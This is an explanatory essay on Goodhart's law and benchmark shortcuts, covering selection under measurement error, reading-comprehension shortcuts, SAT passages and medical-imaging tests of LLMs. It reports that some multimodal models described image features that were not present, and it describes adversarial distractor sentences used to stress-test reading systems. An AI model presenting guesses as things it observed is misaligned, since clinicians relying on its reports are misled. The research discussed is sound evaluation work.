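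*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on something that correlates with ability but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers take more words. If a developer sees this pattern on a benchmark of free-text medical answers and trains a system to write more, its answers will get longer without becoming more informative.

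In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the measure. Suppose hospitals shortlist products by MedQA score, and a vendor who knows this trains its system on leaked test questions. The vendor gains at the expense of the hospitals that set the target. Manheim and Garrabrant see this as the variant closest to Campbell's warning about corrupted indicators.

The variants often occur together, but they need different remedies. Adding test questions reduces the effect of luck in the regressional case, but it doesn't help when a vendor has the answers.

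### When more pressure stops helping

A score that has come partly apart from ability may still be worth raising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the same equation, a measure equal to the true goal plus a discrepancy. They ask what happens to the goal as someone keeps a smaller and smaller fraction of top scorers. For the first example above, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the results are:

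| Systems kept | Correlation of score and ability among them | Their average ability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.64 | 1.57 |
| Top 1% | 0.53 | 2.38 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.46 | 3.01 |

The correlation falls with each step, so the score gets worse at ranking the systems that remain, but their average ability keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this benign. They call it "weak" when the goal stays below its maximum however hard the measure is pushed, and "strong" when the goal falls to its minimum. By Strathern's version of the law, the score in the table is ceasing to be a good measure, but it is still worth using to choose systems.

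The outcome can be worse if E is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains why. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, usually one of them is extreme and the other is ordinary. If only E has a heavy tail, a very high score therefore most likely comes from an extreme value of E.

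An invented case shows how this can reverse the benefit of selection. Keep the first example, but let one system in a thousand have trained on leaked answers that add 6 to its score. Systems scoring above 3 have an average ability of about 2.1, because most of them earned their scores. Raise the bar to 5 and the average drops to about 0.3, since almost every system that clears it had the answers. (This is a lump of large errors, not strictly a heavy tail, but over this range it has the same effect.)

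El-Mhamdi and Hoang and Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out several cases mathematically:

| Ability | Everything else | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with the larger variance | Normal | Average ability keeps rising |
| Within fixed limits | Exponential (thin tail), independent | Average ability rises, then levels off |
| Within fixed limits | Power law (heavy tail), independent | Average ability rises, then falls back to where it started |
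| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent | The score becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail, independent | Among top scorers, a higher score comes to mean lower ability |
| Exponential | Power law, with large errors mostly where ability is low | Average ability falls towards its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from their heavy-tailed cases. They suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive, and that keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule seems too pessimistic as general advice. In the table above, where errors are normal, a correlation of 0.89 supported far stricter selection. In one of their examples where both quantities have heavy tails, the harm appeared only when selecting around the top one in four million.

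El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a content recommender. They tried 100,000 settings of its algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the setting with the highest score achieved only 986 on that goal, while the best available setting achieved 56,539. They don't claim that this toy example is strong evidence about real systems, but it does show that the top-scoring option can be far from the best even when the measure correlates well with the goal overall.

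Most of the 2024 results assume that E is independent of ability, which is doubtful for benchmarks. Weak developers may game a test more because they have no better way to compete. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption, and for normal distributions their formula for the expected ability at a high score becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × S

Here a is the variance of ability, b is the variance of E, and c is the covariance between ability and E, which is negative if weaker systems tend to have more E. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, this gives the familiar 0.8. If a is larger than b, the result is always positive, so selecting by score still helps.

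The bunched field doesn't meet that condition, because a is 0.04 and b is 0.25. If c is −0.08, which means a correlation of −0.8 between ability and E, the multiplier is about −0.31, so we should expect systems with higher scores to be less able. A group of similar systems in which the weaker ones do much more to inflate their scores is enough to produce this result, even without heavy tails.

### The conditions behind the law

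Goodhart's law therefore describes a tendency that arises only when something besides ability (E) affects the score and people choose or reward systems by that score. Selection then damages the ranking most when the systems differ more in E than in ability. People put effort into the wrong thing when E is easier to raise than ability. The pressure does actual harm only when there is a further problem, such as extreme errors, errors concentrated among weak systems, or neglect of valuable work that the test doesn't cover.

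Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built similar conditions into a simulated market of AI developers, customers, funders and regulators. In their model, a gap opens between scores and customer satisfaction when benchmarks emphasise different abilities from the ones customers need and developers discover that working on the benchmark raises scores faster. Keeping the test items and their weighting private narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, since their assumptions partly determine the gap, but it is still a reason not to treat secrecy as a complete remedy.

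All these models simplify a good deal. The equation S = C + E treats ability as a single number, though a system may be good at diagnosis and bad at knowing when to refer a patient. It also treats the test as fixed. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that firms can try to influence what a benchmark rewards, and that they gain more from doing so as the stakes rise. The heavy-tail results describe scores that can rise without limit, whereas accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Majka and El-Mhamdi do not consider adversaries, and they leave for future work how common heavy tails are in real applications.

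Using several benchmarks is an obvious defence against errors that differ from test to test. Kearns argues that many separate measurements should give a better estimate of an ability than any one. But if five medical benchmarks all use multiple-choice questions, a system's skill at eliminating options will raise its score on all five, and averaging the scores won't remove that increase.

The theory also doesn't establish that developers are gaming their scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, compared models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks classed as optimised for with their estimated capabilities on other benchmarks. It used random splits to show how large a difference chance could produce. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores selectively.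 This is evidence against widespread gaming that is large and uneven across developers. It is weaker evidence against gaming that all developers do to a similar degree, because the method also estimates how hard each benchmark is, and a general rise in scores could make a benchmark appear easier.

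## Shortcuts in reading-comprehension tests

A reading test can overstate a system's ability even if no developer tries to game it, because its items may contain shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that leads to the right answer without the ability the test is designed to measure. For example, the invented passage about the Kelder Point lighthouse in the first section contains only one year, 1911. A program that treats "when" as a request for a date can correctly answer "When did the light go dark?" without using anything else in the passage.

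In the equation S = C + E, shortcuts are part of E. They are already present when a test is released, before anyone has competed on it.

### Sorting the questions by hand

In 2015 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, found a way to make reading questions in bulk without writing them by hand. The websites of CNN and the *Daily Mail* summarise each news article in a few bullet points. The researchers removed one name from a bullet point and asked systems to fill the gap using the article. They also replaced every name with a numbered marker, so that a system couldn't rely on what it had learned elsewhere about famous people. This produced more than 1.2 million training questions.

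In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) sorted 100 randomly chosen CNN questions by hand to find out how much reading they required. In 13, the words around the gap also appeared around the answer in the article, so matching the text was enough. In 41, one sentence of the article said the same thing as the bullet point in different words, and in 19 there was only a partial clue, such as a shared phrase. Only two questions required the reader to combine several sentences, although the articles were about 30 sentences long. Even allowing for the small sample, the true share of such questions is unlikely to be above 7%.

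The other 25 questions were probably impossible to answer with confidence. In eight, the software that inserted the markers had made serious mistakes, and 17 seemed too ambiguous or too hard for a person. Chen and colleagues concluded that no system was likely to score much above 75%, except by lucky guesses.

They also wrote a simple program that ranked the names in an article using eight kinds of hand-chosen features, such as how often a name occurs and whether the words next to it match the words next to the gap. It scored 67.9% on the CNN test, compared with 63.8% for the best neural network in DeepMind's original paper. Matching neighbouring words was the most useful feature, and removing it lowered accuracy on the development set by 6.6 points.

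Chen and colleagues also built a neural network, which scored 73.6%. In the hand-sorted sample, both programs answered all 13 matching questions correctly, but the network got 39 of the 41 paraphrases right and the simple program got 32. Recognising that two sentences mean the same thing is arguably part of reading, so a high score on this test reflected some reading ability, though a much narrower one than understanding a news story.

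### Removing the passage or the question

Sorting questions by hand is slow and depends on the sorter's judgement. A partial-input test is easier to repeat. The researcher removes part of each item, such as the passage, and checks whether a system can still find the answer. If the system can, the item didn't require that part.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied this check to five popular datasets. They scrambled the data instead of deleting anything, so that they could leave the models' design unchanged. For the passage-only condition, they kept each passage with its answer but attached a random question. For the question-only condition, they randomised the passage. Where the system has to pick its answer out of the passage, they used gibberish with the possible answers scattered through it. These are some of the results, with accuracy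 in per cent except for SQuAD, where the figures are F1:

| Test | Model | Full item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, task 2 | Key-value memory network | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Key-value memory network | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Children's Book Test, names | Gated Attention Reader | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What, strict version | Gated Attention Reader | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
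| CNN | Gated Attention Reader | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

bAbI did badly. It consists of 20 tasks that a program generates from templates, with a vocabulary of about 150 words. A typical item says who picked up a ball and where they went, then asks where the ball is. Without the right questions, the memory network scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. This is less damning for the tasks with yes-or-no answers, where guessing gets about half right. But on task 20 it scored 100%, just as it did with the right questions. On task 3 it scored 60% without the question and 39% with it, so ordinary training had failed to find even the shortcut.

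In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a story, and the question is the next sentence with one word missing. The system chooses from ten candidates. For missing verbs and prepositions, the memory network did slightly better without the story. This isn't very surprising, since an English speaker could fill many of these gaps from the sentence alone. For missing names, having the story raised accuracy by about 6 points for the memory network but by 24 points for the stronger Gated Attention Reader. So a weak model can make a test look worse than it is, because the model may fail to use a passage that would have helped.

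Kaushik and Lipton also gave a version of the memory network only the last of the 20 sentences. Its accuracy on names was 22.8%, compared with 22.6% when it had the whole story, but on common nouns it fell from 31.6% to 24.8%.

Who-did-What uses pairs of news articles about the same event. The system has to fill in a person's name missing from the first sentence of one article, using the other article and a list of candidates, 3.5 on average. The Gated Attention Reader got more than half of these right even when it wasn't given the correct question. The test keeps real names, and Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the models had memorised facts about particular people.

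Kaushik and Lipton thought CNN was the most carefully designed of the fill-the-gap tests, and its scores fell a long way when either the passage or the question was missing. But a CNN article contains 26 names on average, so blind guessing would score about 4%, and the passage-only model scored 38.3%. The most likely cue is how often a name appears, because a summary tends to mention whoever the article mentions most. Name frequency was also the second most useful feature in Chen and colleagues' simple program. Both papers can be right about CNN, because a partial-input test doesn't detect questions that nobody can answer.

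SQuAD came out best, and Kaushik and Lipton called it "an unusually carefully-designed and challenging" task. This is partly due to its answer format. Guessing a span from a paragraph will score close to zero, whereas guessing among ten options will score 10%. The comparison with the Children's Book Test therefore makes SQuAD look a little better than it should.

A low partial-input score also doesn't show that a system reads. It makes shortcuts that use only the question or only the passage unlikely, but a program could still compare the two superficially. For example, it might find where the question's words cluster in the passage and pick a nearby phrase of the right type. The partial-input test can't detect this shortcut because the shortcut needs both the question and the passage.

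Kaushik and Lipton wanted every paper that introduced a dataset or claimed an improvement to report question-only and passage-only scores. Otherwise, they argued, nobody can tell whether a new model is better at connecting questions with passages or just better at classifying passages. They suspected that authors had an incentive to omit these scores, since reviewers may be more likely to accept a new dataset if its paper leaves out unfavourable checks. This is speculation, but it would help explain why such an easy test was so rare.

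### Adding a distracting sentence

Percy Liang, who had helped to create SQuAD, and Robin Jia, also at Stanford, had looked for the word-matching shortcut a year earlier. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), they added to the end of each passage a sentence that shared many words with the question but didn't answer it. A system that understood the passage should ignore the added sentence.

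To see how they built these sentences, take another question about the lighthouse: "What did the keeper's daughter use to mark the reef during the repairs?" The accepted answer is "an oil lantern". The procedure has four steps:

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "daughter" becomes "son".
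2. The program chooses a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a fixed list that covers 26 types. Suppose it chooses "a copper bell".
3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The keeper's son used a copper bell to mark the reef during the repairs."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the wording. Three others then reject any sentence that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

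The question and the accepted answer stay the same. A person who reads the longer passage learns something about the son, but the question is about the daughter, so the answer is still the lantern.

A program that matches words will probably get this question wrong. The question has six main words: keeper, daughter, use, mark, reef and repairs. The sentence that contains the answer has four of them. The added sentence has five, all except "daughter". If the program picks the object in the sentence with the most matches, it will answer "a copper bell", which scores an F1 of 0.

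Jia and Liang tested 16 published systems on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. In the main version of the experiment, they tried every approved sentence for a question, up to five, and kept the one that led to the system's worst answer. In a milder version, they added one approved sentence at random. They also gave the questions to crowdworkers, taking the majority answer of three people. The F1 scores were:

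| | Original passage | One random sentence | Worst sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 16 systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| ReasoNet (several models combined) | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| BiDAF (several models combined) | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 |
| SQuAD team's own model from 2016 | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| Crowdworkers | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The human score of 79.5 overstates how confusing the added sentences were, because taking the worst of up to five attempts picks out the occasional slips people make on any question. The random version is a fairer comparison, and there people lost 3.4 points while the systems lost nearly 29 on average. The kinds of mistake also differed. When one of the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely changed from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

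The researchers checked 100 of BiDAF's failures by hand to confirm that the added sentences had not changed the correct answer. They found one sentence that a reader might take as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

The distraction was less likely to mislead BiDAF if the question repeated a phrase from the passage. Among the questions that BiDAF still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of the ones it got wrong. We would expect this if BiDAF depended heavily on matching words.

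In a more extreme version, Jia and Liang searched for ten words that would confuse a given system, whether or not they formed a sentence. The average F1 of four systems fell to about 7. This result seems less informative about reading, because the search used each system's own probabilities to choose the words, and those words often lowered other systems' scores much less.

Despite these results, a SQuAD score can still predict how well a system will answer new SQuAD questions, because ordinary Wikipedia articles seldom contain a sentence designed to resemble the question. Later researchers tested this by writing new questions. The results cast doubt on the further conclusion that a system scoring 80 understands what it reads.

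The results also don't show that competition had made the score less meaningful. The SQuAD team's own model, which predated the competition, lost 54% of its score with the worst sentences, and ReasoNet lost 51%. Systems with much higher ordinary scores mostly had higher scores on the altered passages too. But the ranking was less reliable among the leaders. SEDT scored higher than one version of Mnemonic Reader on the original passages (80.1 against 78.5) but lower with the worst sentences (35.0 against 46.6).

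Jia and Liang tried the obvious remedy of training a system, BiDAF, on passages with distracting sentences. Its F1 on the most damaging of these sentences rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they used different fake answers and put the added sentence at the beginning of the passage, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a model without the extra training. The distraction test was useful for finding a weakness, but training on it had apparently taught the model mostly to ignore the last sentence and avoid the usual fake answers.

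### Why training favours shortcuts

BiDAF learned to match words during training, without anyone programming it to. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors on the training questions, regardless of how the model arrives at its answers. If a shortcut works on many of those questions, learning it reduces the errors.

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, tested this explanation by controlling how many training questions had a shortcut. They started with SQuAD questions and made an easy version of each, with a shortcut, and a hard version without one. In one dataset the shortcut was word matching. In the other it was looking for a phrase of the type that the question word calls for, such as a date for "when". The hard version of a passage about Martin Luther gives both the year he entered university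 and the year he received his master's degree, so to answer "When did Luther graduate?" a system has to connect graduating with receiving a degree. The easy version leaves out the year he entered university, so any system that looks for a date will be right.

The team trained BiDAF and a small version of BERT on sets containing between 0% and 90% shortcut questions, then tested them separately on hard and easy questions. On the dataset with question words, BiDAF's F1 on hard questions fell from 69 when the training set had no shortcut questions to 55 when it had 90%. Its F1 on easy questions changed much less. BERT scored higher overall but also got worse at hard questions as the proportion of shortcut questions rose.

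Shortcuts may have caused the fall by crowding out the harder skill, as Lai and colleagues argue. But the training set stayed the same size, so a model trained on 90% shortcut questions also saw only a tenth as many hard ones, which may have been too few to learn the skill from.

Their other experiments give more direct support for crowding out. When they trained BERT on easy questions alone, it reached an F1 of 90 on its training set after 250 training steps, compared with 350 for hard questions. BERT also needed less of its capacity for the easy questions, reaching an F1 of 91 with 96 of the units in its last layer, compared with 384 for the hard ones.

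Trained on a mixture of both kinds, the models improved on easy questions first. When only 10% of the training questions had a shortcut, BiDAF's score on hard questions kept rising to above 60, because most of the remaining errors were on hard questions. When 90% had one, that score stayed roughly level after the first few hundred steps. A model that has learned the shortcut already gets nearly all of such a training set right, so it has few errors left from which to learn anything else.

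This resembles the engineer in the previous section who spends a week on E because it raises the score faster, except that here no person has to make the choice. A developer who wants only to build a model that reads well may therefore end up with one that matches words. The experiments don't show what proportion of SQuAD's own questions have shortcuts, because Lai and colleagues set the proportions themselves. Automatic translation also left a few of their questions unanswerable. Still, the experiments suggest that the proportion matters, and later datasets tried to reduce it.

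### Bowman on old failures

By 2021 many researchers were citing the distraction experiment as proof that AI systems could not read. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that this had become misleading. The systems in the experiment dated from before BERT, and newer ones did much better on the same data. He gave these F1 scores:

| Model | Year | Original passage | One random sentence | Worst sentence |
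|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (several models combined) | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

In two years, the gap between the models' score on the worst sentences and a perfect score fell by about half, from 61 points to 31. Yet Bowman found that papers still cited the 2017 result without mentioning how old the models were. One prominent paper from 2020 used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

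He thought the problem went beyond this one experiment. He looked at ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. Careful analysis takes time, so some delay is reasonable. But a reader who compares the latest successes with the latest papers on failures may be comparing two generations of systems without noticing.

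Bowman also criticised tests made up only of questions that a particular model gets wrong. Such a test can be built for any model that ever makes a mistake, and the model will score zero on it no matter how capable it is. This criticism is fairly strong against the search for ten confusing words, and weaker against the random sentences, which Jia and Liang chose without using the model.

He worried most that researchers would lose credibility. If they tell a company that its system understands nothing, when the company can see that it works, the company will have less reason to believe their warnings about bias or other harms. He accepted that exaggerated claims of success were also a serious problem.

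His complaint about the citations seems right, but the newer scores don't mean the original experiment was mistaken. XLNet-Base scored within about two points of the usual human figure on ordinary SQuAD passages. Adding a random distracting sentence lowered its score by 12 points, compared with 3.4 for people. This weakness was much smaller than ReasoNet's, but it didn't show up in XLNet-Base's score on ordinary passages.

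The same caution applies to Bowman's own table. He knew of no results on this data from the leading models of 2021, and the XLNet figures are as poor a guide to the systems of 2026 as the ReasoNet figures were to XLNet.

### Students without the passages

Psychologists found a similar weakness in tests for people long before SQuAD. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) ran two experiments with 197 college students, using multiple-choice reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. When the researchers removed the passages, the students still scored well above chance. Students who did well without the passages also tended to score high on the verbal part of the SAT. The researchers concluded that the reading questions substantially measured something other than reading comprehension.

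*Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* reported much the same result for the revised SAT introduced in 1994. It judged more than 60% of the questions to be flawed.

Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked students how they had answered the questions without the passages. The SAT printed several questions about each passage, and students most often said they had chosen answers that fitted the other questions or had used the whole set to work out what the missing passage was about. These two methods also tended to be more successful than the others.

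In the same study, 350 high-school students answered the questions without the passages, and the researchers compared them with 10,000 who had taken the test normally. According to Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, the students without passages did worse, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. That maximum is surprisingly small for a reading test, but Powers and Wilson had chosen the students for their good verbal skills, so the comparison may understate how much the passages helped.

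Freedle and Kostin, researchers at the organisation that produced the SAT, defended the exam. In 1994 they found that features of the passage predicted a question's difficulty much better than features of the question itself. The Katz group summarised this argument in its reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, and again cited the strong correlation between scores with and without passages.

Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, explained that correlation by arguing that students look for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage, so the two tasks draw on some of the same thinking. They found that students without the passage guessed better when it had more questions attached, because each question revealed a little more about the missing text. The correlation between scores with and without the passage also rose. They concluded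 that the SAT was probably a valid test of reading.

The correlation can't settle the matter, because both sides predict it. If students can answer a question without the passage, the question seems a poor way to find out whether they understood the passage. But a student who can work out the subject of a missing text from a few questions has shown some of the skill that good readers use, and can very likely read too. The test score may therefore not badly mislead a university that wants to know whether an applicant will cope with difficult books.

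The same inference is much weaker for the models that Kaushik and Lipton tested. A memory network that gets 100% on a bAbI task without the questions has found a regularity in the templates, and we have no reason to expect it to read anything else. The students had to improvise, mostly with abilities they already had, while the network had trained on many scrambled examples and could learn patterns that no student would notice in one sitting.

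Test designers can remove some of the cues. The College Board now attaches a single question to each short passage in the digital SAT. Students should therefore be unable to piece together a passage from its other questions, though they could still eliminate implausible options. An LLM, however, may also answer a SQuAD question without the passage because it learned the fact from Wikipedia during training. A partial-input test can't distinguish this from the use of a cue in the question's wording.

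## Shortcuts in medical tests

Medical AI researchers encountered shortcuts before anyone gave a language model a licensing exam. In the 2010s, many groups trained programs to find disease in images, and some programs learned cues unrelated to the patient's body. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) mentions a program that identified melanoma by the ruler in the photograph. Doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them, so a ruler was a fairly good sign of cancer.

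### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two sources, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

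Another network identified which of the two sources an image came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. Hospitals use different scanners and settings, and technicians place metal letters on the image to mark left and right. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that a program could score well just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the images by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

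The researchers also built training sets in which the two sources differed only in how common pneumonia was. A tenfold difference raised the network's score on images from those sources but not on images from Indiana, so the extra points belong to E in S = C + E.

Alex DeGrave and colleagues found the same fault in 2021 in programs for detecting COVID-19 from X-rays. Researchers had often used one collection for X-rays of infected patients and another for those of uninfected people, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. The programs relied partly on the lettered markers and the position of the patient's shoulders, and they did much worse on images from other hospitals.

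Something similar happened with bAbI, where a network found regularities in the templates that a person would never use. But a hospital cue can also be real evidence. Staff often use a portable scanner for patients who are too ill to move, and those patients are more likely to have pneumonia. A program that recognises portable scans may therefore be right more often, for a reason that holds in many hospitals. However, the doctor who ordered the scan already knows how ill the patient is and wants to know what the lungs show. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends partly on what the user needs the answer for, which makes medical tests harder to interpret than reading tests.

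### Taking away the image

In 2025 a team at Microsoft ran partial-input tests on LLMs that accept images as well as text. They used picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and case quizzes from *JAMA*, another medical journal. Each item has a short case history, one or more images and a list of possible answers. The team's preprint, which preceded a paper in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, gives these accuracies in per cent:

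| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 67.0 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 37.3 |

GPT-5's score on the 1,141 JAMA items fell by less than four points when it couldn't see the images. The items themselves partly explain this small drop. Three board-certified clinicians rated several benchmarks on ten features, including whether a doctor could answer from the text alone, and judged that the JAMA set was mostly solvable that way. They judged that the NEJM set required both close study of the images and several steps of reasoning. A high JAMA score may therefore be good evidence of skill with written cases, but it is very weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

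The team then selected 175 NEJM items that they judged impossible to answer properly without the image. These items have five options, so random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also scored about 37% or 38% from the text alone, and o4-mini scored 33.7%.

Clinicians also use information beyond the image, such as the patient's age and history and how common each disease is. Suppose a history makes one diagnosis 60% likely and four others 10% each. A doctor who can't see the image should choose the first, and will be right 60% of the time without using a shortcut.

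Less than that is enough to explain GPT-5's score of 37.7%. A reader who could rule out two of the five options from the text and then guessed would score 33%, and one who could rule out three would score 50%. Many patient histories probably make this possible even when they don't contain enough information to determine the answer. A model may also have seen the quiz and its answer during training.

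Medical tests are only loosely comparable to reading tests here. The text of a medical case is part of the evidence, so a competent doctor should score above chance even without the image. The partial-input test still shows how much the image contributed to the score, but a small contribution is not necessarily a fault in the model.

A model asked to interpret a missing X-ray should disclose that it has no image, just as a doctor should. GPT-4o often refused to choose an answer when the image was missing, which lowered its score on the 175 items to 3.4%, by far the lowest of the five models. Accuracy scoring counts these refusals as failures, though refusing is probably the best available response for a patient. A large drop in score after the image is removed is therefore not always worse than a small one.

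The Microsoft team also read samples of the models' explanations for their answers to image questions. In some, the model chose the right answer but described features that weren't in the image. In others, it misread the image and then built a longer argument on the mistake. It may be reasonable for a model to guess from the patient's history or base rates, but that doesn't justify presenting the guess as something it saw, because a busy doctor could take it for independent confirmation.

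### Changing the picture

A better test of whether a model uses an image is to change the image and see whether the answer changes. The Microsoft team replaced the picture in some NEJM items with one that supported a different option, left the text unchanged, and counted the new option as correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, and o3's from 76.7% to 52.5%.

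These large drops don't mean that the models ignore pictures. If GPT-5 had ignored them, it would have given the same answers as before. Of those answers, 83.3% matched the original correct answers, so at most 16.7% could have matched the new ones. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, so it must have switched to the new correct answer on at least 35% of the items.

Some of the failures may also have been reasonable. Suppose a patient's history makes one diagnosis 60% likely and another 10%, and the new picture is four times as likely with the second disease as with any of the others. The odds are then 60 to 40 in favor of the first diagnosis over the second, and the doctor should stay with the first. If the picture is 20 times as likely with the second disease, the odds are 200 to 60 in favor of the second, and the doctor should switch. A swapped picture is therefore a fair test only if it is clear enough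 to outweigh a history written for another disease. NEJM's pictures tend to be striking, so good reasoning probably doesn't explain most of the errors, but nobody can tell how many it explains without giving the altered items to doctors.

*The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark covering orthopaedics and sports medicine. One task pairs a written history with an image of the wrong part of the body, such as a knee injury with a shoulder scan. A model passes only if it points out the contradiction. In a typical failure, the model reports a torn knee ligament on the shoulder scan. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often ignored visual evidence that contradicted the text.

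An image of a shoulder can't show a knee ligament, whatever the base rate of knee injuries. But the prompt did ask for a diagnosis, and a model trained to follow instructions may give one instead of replying that the wrong file is attached. That would be a different weakness from failing to recognize the shoulder, and probably an easier one to fix, but it would be just as dangerous in a clinic when someone attaches the wrong file.

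### Changing the wrong answers

Multiple-choice options can contain cues of their own. The Microsoft team first tested for these by shuffling the options on the 175 items that need the image. GPT-5's text-only score fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, which the team took as a sign that it relied partly on the position of the options. This evidence seems weak, because the fall amounts to ten questions, and the same shuffling raised GPT-5's score by eight questions when it had the image. There is no good reason for shuffling to help, so chance can probably move the score by about that much in either direction.

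Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. The team swapped between one and four of them for other plausible diagnoses and kept the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy was:

| Wrong options replaced | Text only | With image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7 | 66.3 |
| 1 | 33.1 | 69.7 |
| 2 | 29.2 | 73.7 |
| 3 | 24.3 | 86.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 90.9 |

Without the image, GPT-5 did no better than chance once all four were replaced. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini also scored 20% or just below. The team concluded that the models had relied on superficial patterns in the original options. For instance, if GPT-5 had memorized which answer went with a familiar set of options, changing the set would remove that cue.

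But the right-hand column suggests another explanation. GPT-5 did far better with the image once the options had changed, so the new items were easier for anyone who could see it. The original quiz writers probably chose wrong answers that look like the right one, and the replacements were easier to tell apart by eye. If the replacements also fitted the written history as well as the right answer did, the text no longer favoured any option, and a reader reasoning honestly from it would fall to 20% too. Both explanations predict all the results in the table. Asking doctors to answer both versions from the text alone would help distinguish between the explanations.

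The team also tried replacing one wrong option with "unknown". Without the image, "unknown" is arguably the honest choice on these items. Yet GPT-5's score rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.1% to 45.7%. Most likely, the models ruled out "unknown" and chose among the four remaining diagnoses.

### Removing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a different change to MedQA, which has no images. They replaced the right option in 100 questions with "None of the other answers". In the invented thyroid question from the first section, the choices would become methimazole, none of the other answers, propranolol and prednisone. Someone who knows that levothyroxine treats an underactive thyroid will notice that it is missing and choose the new option. A clinician checked every altered question and kept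 the 68 in which "None of the other answers" was clearly correct.

Bedi and colleagues tested six models in March and April 2025, asking each to reason step by step. All six did worse on the altered questions:

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points. DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions.

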